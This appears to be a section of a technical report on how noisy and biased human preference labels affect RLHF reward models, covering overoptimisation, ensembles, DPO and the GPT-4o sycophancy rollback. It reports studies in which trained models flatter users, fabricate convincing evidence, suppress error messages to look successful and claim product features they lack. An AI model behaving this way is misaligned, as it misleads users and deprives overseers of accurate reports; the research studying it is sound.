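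Their experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The same trend appeared when 33.6% of the labels were wrong, though reaching a given gain could take more comparisons. The logarithm may explain why so many errors can be tolerable. If labels were flipped uniformly at that rate, each comparison would be worth about a ninth of a clean one, but dividing 300,000 comparisons by nine lowers √log M by less than 10%. This rough calculation applies only if the errors reduce the effective amount of data without changing which answers rank highest.

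### Uniform flips and errors on particular pairs

Two datasets with the same flip rate can train very different policies. Suppose half of the pairs have a true gap of 4 and the other half a gap of 0.2, and slips reverse 20% of all picks. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the result depends on where the slips fall:

| Slips | Learned gap for clear pairs | How often the policy gives the clearly worse answer |
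|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2% |
| 20% of all pairs | 1.32 | 21% |
| 40% of close pairs only | 4 | 2% |
| 40% of clear pairs only | 0.39 | 40% |

Mistakes on pairs of nearly equal quality do almost no harm because either answer would do. But a pair can be hard to judge even when one answer is much better. For example, a fluent medical answer with one dangerous sentence may be far worse than the other answer, though few raters notice. Errors on such pairs belong in the last row of the table, and if most raters miss the sentence, the learned ranking will favor the dangerous answer.

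Im and Li expect their bound to apply to uneven flip rates if the average rate replaces e. The table and the simulations by Luo and colleagues suggest that this substitution is safe only when the rates are unrelated to the content of the pairs.

Experiments on simulated robots also show large differences at equal flip rates. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used RIME, a training method designed to detect and correct uniform flips. They compared these flips with errors on pairs of similar movements ("distance") and errors on pairs that the reward model itself found hardest to separate ("margin"). Average returns over five runs, where higher is better, included:

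| Task and flip rate | Uniform | Distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 30% | 363 | 517 | 498 |
| Two-legged walking, 40% | 120 | 360 | 113 |
| Running, 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 |
| Running, 40% | 309 | 270 | 2 |

Results varied widely between runs, and no type of error was the most harmful on every task. The margin errors are also more severe than those an uncertain human would make. The simulation reversed every choice below a certain margin, whereas a rater who cannot tell two clips apart would guess correctly half of the time. Consistent reversals train the reward model to rank the clips in the wrong order, rather than to score them about equally, as guesses would.

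In one easy task, a real judge's errors did less harm than uniform random errors at the same rate. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model to compare pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. The model was wrong on 45.8% of pairs, mostly those with similar images, yet the policy trained on its choices scored −201, compared with −2,237 for the policy trained with uniform flips. In a harder football task, the robot did not learn to score with any judge they tried, and the ball was sometimes almost hidden behind the goal.

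Human comparisons seem to combine both patterns. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) treats error rates that vary from pair to pair as a much more natural assumption than a uniform rate. If the researchers on the 2020 summarisation project made independent errors, their agreement rates imply that each was wrong on about 23% of the hardest pairs and 11% of the easiest. A uniform flip rate can't account for that difference. A Bradley–Terry rater would almost never err on very clear pairs, so the model may miss occasional slips there. Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect different values, however.

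*PLC-DPO* (2026) distinguishes flipped pairs from pairs that carry no preference information. Reversing the recorded pick on such a pair would correct nothing.

A single label also gives little evidence of whether someone flipped it. Luo and colleagues prove that even a judge who knows the true reward gap, and considers a flip as likely as not, will be wrong about whether the label was flipped with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 2% for a gap of 4. Flips are therefore easiest to detect on pairs with a large gap, where they also do the most damage.

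## How optimisation exploits errors in a reward model trained on noisy labels

When a policy is trained directly on raters' scores, each rating has a new error, so later scores tend to offset one that was too high by chance. Using a reward model removes this protection because the developer fits it once to a finite set of comparisons, then queries it throughout training without consulting the raters again. If chance errors in the comparisons led the reward model to overrate an answer, it will overrate that answer every time the policy produces it.

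Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.2, so that raters prefer it 55% of the time, and the developer collects 25 comparisons of the two. B wins most of the comparisons in about 31% of such datasets. If slips also reverse a quarter of the picks, that rises to about 40%. The slips are random, and another 25 comparisons might well put A ahead, but training uses only one dataset. If B wins most of the comparisons in that dataset, the reward model keeps ranking B above A, and further training of the policy only makes B more likely. Chance errors can also spread to other answers, because a reward model uses the same parameters for all of them. If slips happen to favour a few answers with bullet points, the model may overrate bullet points everywhere.

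### The selection effect

A policy that searches for high reward does not meet these fixed errors evenly. Take 16 equally good answers, and suppose the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The model overrates the top-scoring answer by 1.77 on average, because a large positive error is what put it on top. The figure grows with the number of answers searched, roughly as the square root of the logarithm. The last two columns below show what happens if the answers' true quality also varies, independently of the errors and with the same standard deviation:

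| Answers searched | Overrating of the winner, equal quality | Winner's score, varying quality | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Searching more answers for the highest score still finds better ones, but when true quality and the reward model's errors vary equally, quality rises on average only half as much as the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for normally distributed quality and errors: each extra unit of score brings an average of Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) units of quality. Errors of this kind can shrink the gain from searching but never make average quality fall as the score rises. Something else must therefore explain overoptimisation, the stage of training at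 which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

### Overoptimisation against a gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation systematically, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward because human labels would have cost too much. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised against these smaller models by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, which samples n answers from an unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward.

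With both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly losses offset it, so best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results from searches of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it on searches of up to 60,000.

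Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward took longer to fall. Training once on four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher gold reward, but making four passes through the original comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass. We should expect this if the reward model's errors come from chance patterns and gaps in a finite dataset.

The labels in these experiments contained no noise, since the answer with the higher gold reward always won. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require rater error, because a small reward model trained on limited data makes enough mistakes of its own to cause it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to outputs unlike those in the training comparisons. They also note that their design excludes any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

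### Adding noise to the labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models, both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels wrong. They also tested an ensemble of five reward models as a defence, combining the models' scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

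Suppose five reward models all give one answer a score of 2, and give another 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9. The second answer has the higher average, 2.6 to 2, so a single faulty model is enough to mislead a policy trained on the average. Ranking the answers by their lowest score puts the first ahead, 2 to 1. Subtracting any reasonable penalty for variance from the average also puts the first ahead, because its scores have zero variance and the second answer's have a variance of 10.24.

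In best-of-n searches of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles gave a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than a single reward model did with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Averaging still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the two cautious methods did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which removed a significant part of the gain.

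The five reward models' scores differed much more from the start when the labels were noisy. The variance among the scores grew about 2.5 times as the policy trained on their average, compared with about 20% when training penalised the variance. The policy was evidently moving towards outputs that at least some of the models scored wrongly.

All five models learned from the same labels, including the wrong ones, and differed only in the starting values of their scoring layer and the order of the data. Their disagreement can reveal an error only if the five make it to different degrees. If the labels led all five to overrate the same kind of answer equally, even the lowest score would be too high. Ensembles also take more computing resources than a single model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three scoring layers needs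 fewer resources than a full ensemble and also reduced the fall in gold reward.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, asked whether simulated raters have to be as inconsistent as people to reproduce overoptimisation. They built 13 simulated raters by giving different prompts to several language models, then reversed 25% of the resulting picks at random. For comparison, they also trained policies on picks from human crowdworkers and from GPT-4 with a single prompt. Their measure of rating variance is how often one pick differs from the majority of three others:

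| Source of picks | Rating variance | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters with random flips | 0.43 | Yes |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 0.10 | No |

In a further test, overoptimisation was strongest with both varied raters and label flips, but it also seemed to occur with flips alone. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent ratings degrade the reward model, which the policy then exploits.

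This seems to conflict with the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues found with clean labels, but the two studies were designed differently. The AlpacaFarm reward models had about 7 billion parameters, more than any learned reward model in Gao and colleagues' study, and may have needed more optimisation against them before the gold reward fell. The same GPT-4 prompt also produced the training preferences and judged the results, so a policy that exploited GPT-4's biases would have appeared to improve. The most likely interpretation is that noise makes overoptimisation begin sooner.

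Human judges also compared the trained policies' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The policy trained on the noisy simulated raters won 43% of the time, no better than the 44% before reinforcement learning. The policy trained on the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%. The policy trained on human picks won 55%, even though those picks were much noisier than GPT-4's, so the amount of noise was not the only thing that mattered.

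### Errors that ordinary accuracy tests miss

A reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still give a policy poor guidance. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested reward models on pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. A consistent reward model should score each answer higher with its own question than with the other one. Models with 7 billion parameters chose the right answer to a question 53.6% of the time and the right question for an answer 49.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored about 82% on both tasks. The same kind of reward model scored 75.6% on ordinary held-out comparisons.

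The researchers then gave one reward model extra training on such pairs and used it to train a chatbot. On 500 questions from Stack Exchange, human judges preferred this chatbot's answer 42.2% of the time and the answer from a chatbot trained with the standard reward model 31.1% of the time. Ratings of usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, while relevance and factual accuracy barely changed. The extra training may have helped in ways other than improving consistency. The inconsistency was also in the reward model rather than the raters, so the study does not show how much of it came from noisy labels. It does show that a defect in a reward model can affect the policy without lowering the usual accuracy score.

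### Reinforcement learning, best-of-n and DPO

Best-of-n chooses among answers sampled from the initial policy, so its KL divergence from that policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in steps, each building on the last, so it can reach outputs that the initial policy would almost never write. Gao and colleagues found that it needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When they compared the methods at equal learned reward, the gold reward curves looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. In their experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold reward available at a given divergence, though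 they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it overoptimises too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. As they loosened the KL penalty, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. With loose penalties, the largest models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and the largest declined little or not at all with IPO.

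Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. The DPO loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. The probabilities of both often fall during training, and the lost probability shifts to other outputs, including ones nobody compared. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO's win rates, but a simple quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence that the two methods fail for the same reason.

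### Larger reward models and fresh labels

Collecting new comparisons during training directly counters the selection effect, because raters then judge the outputs that optimisation has selected. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total movement d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add b × d × log k to the gold reward. By that formula, going from one round to two adds more than twice as much as going from three to four.

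*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested iterated RLHF over four rounds, with a gold reward model labelling 1,000 prompts per round. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive, but some overoptimisation remained, and the gains had levelled off after the third round. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest batch also beat a single round, so the improvement did not come only from having more data.

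Fresh labels helped less once a policy had already overoptimised. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting the policy from its original state in each round. When they continued from the previous policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently outperformed those with 70 million.

Making a reward model larger can keep improving the policy even after the reward model is larger than the policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. The policies kept producing new pairs of stories for DPO, but each judge stayed fixed, so its errors were not corrected during training. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the peak gold rating rose from 1488 with a judge of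 the same size to 1719 with the largest judge.

More accurate judges did not reliably train better policies. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the gold model on existing stories, but in seven of eight matched settings they produced policies with lower peak ratings than judges that answered at once. One reasoning judge trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The comparison may have favoured judges that answered without reasoning, because the gold model did the same, and evaluation by a different judge showed no clear difference between the resulting stories. Even a high gold rating did not guarantee good writing, since in one setting 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy began with the same line.

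### When harmless noise becomes harmful

Even if a reward model's errors average zero for every kind of answer, searching for the highest-scoring answer can produce a bad one when the errors vary more for some kinds than for others. Suppose 99 in 100 answers are ordinary, with a quality of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The remaining answer is unlike anything the raters compared, with a quality of −2 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. In a search of 100 answers with this mix, the unusual answer scores highest about 14% of the time. In a search of 1,000, one of the ten unusual answers scores highest about 70% of the time, and the average quality of the chosen answer drops from −0.3 to −1.4. The reward model is equally accurate in both searches, but the larger one has more chances to find a bad answer with a large positive error.

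How far a policy can safely search therefore depends on how much information the labels contain. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests that the KL divergence should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, that would mean searching about ten times as many answers after collecting ten times as many comparisons. If 25% of labels are randomly flipped, each comparison carries roughly a quarter of the information of a clean one when the answers are close in quality, so by the same rough calculation the developer should search only a quarter as many answers. The same label noise can therefore do no visible harm in a short search but cause a decline in a longer one.

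The learned reward keeps rising during this decline, so a developer cannot use it to detect the problem. The developer needs new ratings of the policy's latest outputs, from raters who do not share the error that the policy has learned to exploit.

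## Errors that most raters share

New ratings can correct a reward model only if the raters notice its mistake. If most of them would make the same mistake, each new batch of comparisons reinforces it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A single rater then picks the wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote of 5 raters picks it 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 picks it 98% of the time.

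Agreement between raters can even rise as an error spreads among them. If a wrong answer misleads 60% of raters, two raters agree on 52% of such comparisons, which is low enough that it might alert the developer. If it misleads 90%, they agree on 82%.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* distinguishes correlated errors from a bias shared across the rater pool. Correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding raters. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is never more precise than that of five independent raters, however many raters are added. If raters tend to err in the same direction, the average is biased even when each rater errs independently of the others.

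### How training amplifies a shared bias

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them. Let t = 1/β, so that a larger t tilts the policy further towards the learned reward. Differentiating the logarithm of that solution with respect to t gives:

rate of change of log π(y | x) = r(x, y) − average reward under π

Now let g(x, y) measure some feature of an answer, such as its length in words. Multiplying each answer's g by the change in its probability, and adding up over all answers, gives the amplification rule:

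rate of change of average g = average of g × (r − average r) = Cov(g, r)

The feature grows if answers with more of it tend to earn more reward, for whatever reason. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the matching result for the total change from the reference policy. That change equals the covariance between g and exp(t·r) under the reference policy, divided by Z(x). (They write β where this report writes t.) They also prove a similar rule for best-of-n selection.

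For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between answers with and without it, where p is the feature's current probability. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and a shared bias gives every agreeing answer 0.5 more reward than every correction. The trained policy agrees 29% of the time at β = 1, 40% at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.1. Raters with this bias pick the agreeing answer in only 62% of comparisons, so a mild bias in the ratings can make the policy agree almost always when β is small.

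The direction of change can also reverse as training continues. Suppose every correction receives a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers receive 0 and the other 10%, which are very charming, receive 4. Corrections then have the higher average reward. If the reference policy agrees half the time, the trained policy agrees 48% of the time at β = 5 but 70% at β = 1, because the stronger optimisation at β = 1 concentrates on the few charming answers.

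Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing answers exactly when the average log-odds of picking the agreeing answer over the correction are positive. Raters can prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs without meeting this condition. For example, if they pick it 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but pick the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.28 and corrections get the higher reward on average.

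### Long and confident answers

Longer answers can deserve higher ratings because they may cover more of the question, so a preference for length is a bias only where the extra words add nothing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, in which a policy's answers became longer and worse as it learned from a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes.

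Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how confident wording affects human ratings. They gave language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative, and to use either simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 1,500 outputs, marked their errors and rated their tone. The researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves.

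Crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, especially in assertive outputs. They reported more factual errors than usual in cautious outputs, but the researchers found fewer, perhaps partly because these outputs were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). This is weak evidence of bias, because good answers may also sound more assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex outputs, so raters who trusted complex wording were partly right. The mismatch between raters and researchers over errors in assertive outputs is stronger evidence of bias, although the researchers acknowledge that their own labels may be biased.

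Measuring agreement would not have exposed the problem. In an earlier part of the study, crowdworkers' chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good. Yet the crowdworkers marked answers as less factual when the researchers had paired them with the wrong question, which suggests that a poor overall impression influenced their judgement of the facts.

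### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a user's stated opinion alone led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and claims of expertise barely changed the rate.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that human ratings contribute to sycophancy. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer raters preferred. The model was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance that an answer was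 preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

Sharma and colleagues then used 266 misconceptions to compare replies that persuasively agreed with a misconception against replies that corrected it. The reward model used for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but it still scored agreement higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so a wish for flattery cannot explain their mistakes. The test was also unusually hard, because the researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts.

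Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against this reward model, while using it for best-of-n selection from another model reduced two forms. The amplification rule is consistent with both results, since the covariance depends on which answers the policy produces.

Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the rule predicts. The researchers explicitly instructed a model to agree when generating the agreeing answers, so that share may differ for answers a policy would write without that instruction.

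### Which features a reward model absorbs

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured what a reward model learns by comparing it before and after training on HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the answers for 19 features, then ran a regression to estimate how much each feature added to the reward with the others held constant.

The reward model scored harmless answers 0.85 lower than harmful ones before this training and 2.09 higher afterwards. Its bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the human ratings partly corrected a stylistic bias that the model already had.

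The trained reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs, including 8% that the earlier version had ranked correctly. Raters probably mislabeled some of these pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that both versions misranked, compared with 86% of the pairs that both ranked correctly. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also share a bias of their own.

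Revel and colleagues then had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human picks fell from 74% to 71%. It was modestly sensitive to tone. Making the preferred answer less positive, or the rejected one more positive, raised the odds of a new error by about 12–13%.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Raters often cannot tell whether an answer is right. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), physics students rated the correctness of AI feedback on their work. They gave correct feedback an average of 4.3 and incorrect feedback 4.0. That difference could easily be chance, but only nine students received incorrect feedback, too few to rule out a real difference.

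Wen and colleagues asked whether training exploits this weakness. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results within 3 minutes for a story question or 10 minutes for a program. Correctness barely improved after training, but people accepted wrong outputs more often:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
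|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models fabricated more believable evidence and wrote less readable programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the original study's setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models never received the story, so they could not check an answer against it. The policy received such a short extract that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training.

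They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming models, but their result still undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF causes the effect. The original experiment is better evidence of what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model can find the right answer, so the policy can earn more reward only by sounding right.

Optimisation can make errors more obvious. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), training a model for persuasion produced fabrications that became easier to identify as training went on, while the model itself became worse at recognising them.

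### When raters see only part of the result

A rater who sees only part of an outcome has to guess the rest. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks, and a failure without an error message looks the same as a success. Raters believe that a clean screen means success 95% of the time, so they score it 0.95, and they score a visible error message 0. The agent averages 0.38 if it shows its errors and 0.95 if it suppresses them, although it completes the same number of tasks either way. By suppressing errors, it also scores higher than an agent that completes 60% of its tasks and shows its errors, which averages 0.57. Adding more raters would not help because they would all see the same clean screen.

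If sceptical raters score a clean screen at only 0.6, the policy can score higher by adding pages of evidence that the user doesn't need, even if this makes the result slightly worse.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built on work by Lang and colleagues (2024) to study a case of this kind. In a simulated shop, users saw only the price of each product and asked an assistant about a feature they wanted. Training a Llama 3 model for immediate user satisfaction made it far more likely to claim that the product had the feature. Such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it had been told that the product lacked it. Separate multiple-choice questions suggested that training had changed what the model reported more than what it internally treated as true.

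### What raters believe about the agent

Raters also judge an action by what they expect the agent to do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a car that sometimes swerves. Raters who overestimate the car will teach it to take a road it cannot drive safely.

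Dandekar and colleagues compare the raters' belief with the belief that would produce the best trained policy. If the two differ by δ about the long-run value of one action in one situation, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most:

δ / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much each later reward counts. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss can be as large as 5. The proof assumes error-free comparisons of single steps and a policy that stores a separate choice for every situation. A neural network shares parameters between situations, so one false belief could also affect its behaviour in other situations.

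The researchers then simulated an agent crossing a grid with a cliff, where the agent sometimes moved at random. Average returns were:

| Chance of a random move | Rater assumes no random moves | Rater knows the true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 0.3 | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 0.5 | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs helped when the agent was erratic, but the raters' optimism did better when random moves were rare.

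In a driving study with 46 people per group, participants watched a simulated car drive well, watched it crash, or saw no video. They then compared clips of faster and more cautious driving. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence. The study shows that a single video can shift a group's ratings in one direction, but the researchers did not train a policy on those ratings.

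### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after users complained of excessive flattery. OpenAI said the April 25 update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. In its early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

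The amplification rule explains how a useful extra signal could do this. Covariances add, so if the total reward is the primary reward plus w times the thumbs reward, then:

Cov(flattery, total) = Cov(flattery, primary) + w × Cov(flattery, thumbs)

If the two covariances on the right are −0.10 and 0.15, flattery decreases at w = 0.5 but increases at w = 1.

The case shows that users' immediate approval can favour an overly flattering model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI released it because trials with users had positive results. The account suggests but does not show that the thumbs data caused the flattery, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says that each change "may have played a part".

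The case is also weaker evidence about paid raters, who usually judge answers to other people's questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophancy, because that person is more likely to hold the misconception it contains.

### Telling a bias from a preference

People may prefer an agreeable answer because the user is right, or because a grieving person needs comfort more than correction. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this reply by separating valid claims from invalid ones. A language model graded how agreeable each answer was. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

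| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was stronger on valid factual claims than on invalid moral ones, which supports the reply. The pattern was reversed in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts. The preference almost disappeared in Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries to study diverse values. The preference therefore depends partly on who the raters are and what task they are given.

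Raters can train a sycophantic policy even when their preferences are justified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn that agreeing with the user is good in general and then reward agreement when the user is wrong.

Developers can test whether an apparent bias is a mistake or a real preference by giving raters more information. If raters stop preferring a confident answer once they see a fact-check, they were mistaken by their own standards. If they still choose a gentler answer after learning that both contain the same facts, they probably want gentleness. Asking people whether a model is flattering them is less reliable. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

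## Raters who want different things

Two raters can know the same facts, make no mistakes and still prefer different answers. A developer who treats their disagreement as noise wrongly assumes that they share one true preference.

### Where disagreement comes from

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual ratings behind two datasets whose builders had released only combined verdicts. For MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. For HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs, including pairs the builders had removed from the public version for high disagreement. Raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

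The researchers sorted small samples of these contested pairs by cause. One pair could have several causes, and the most common were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
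| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rating mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the answers and had no repeated ratings, so they could not tell whether a rater's preference for short answers was lasting or temporary.

When raters disagree about which of two answers is better, a reward model should ideally give both similar scores. One model that Zhang and colleagues trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between answers when raters agreed, and 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every individual rating instead made reward models less confident but no better at recognising contested pairs. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, Bradley–Terry models predicted a smaller gap for the contested pair only 44% to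 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Training a policy on such rewards pushes it towards one answer about as strongly as if every rater preferred it.

Forced-choice forms add to the problem. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants accepted or rejected each of three answers to a prompt separately. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two of the three people who judged them. This is weak evidence of shared views, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce 80%. But when raters are this permissive, choosing one winner discards answers that most of them would accept.

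### How one reward combines conflicting preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The assistant's reward model receives no information about who gave each rating, so income is hidden context.

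Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when an answer covers the grant, and 20% gain 10. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. If everyone picks the answer that suits them, the answer that covers the grant wins 20% of comparisons, so the learned reward gap is log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the trained policy covers the grant 20% of the time. It would do so 77% of the time if its reward were the average benefit, and collecting more ratings would not correct this difference.

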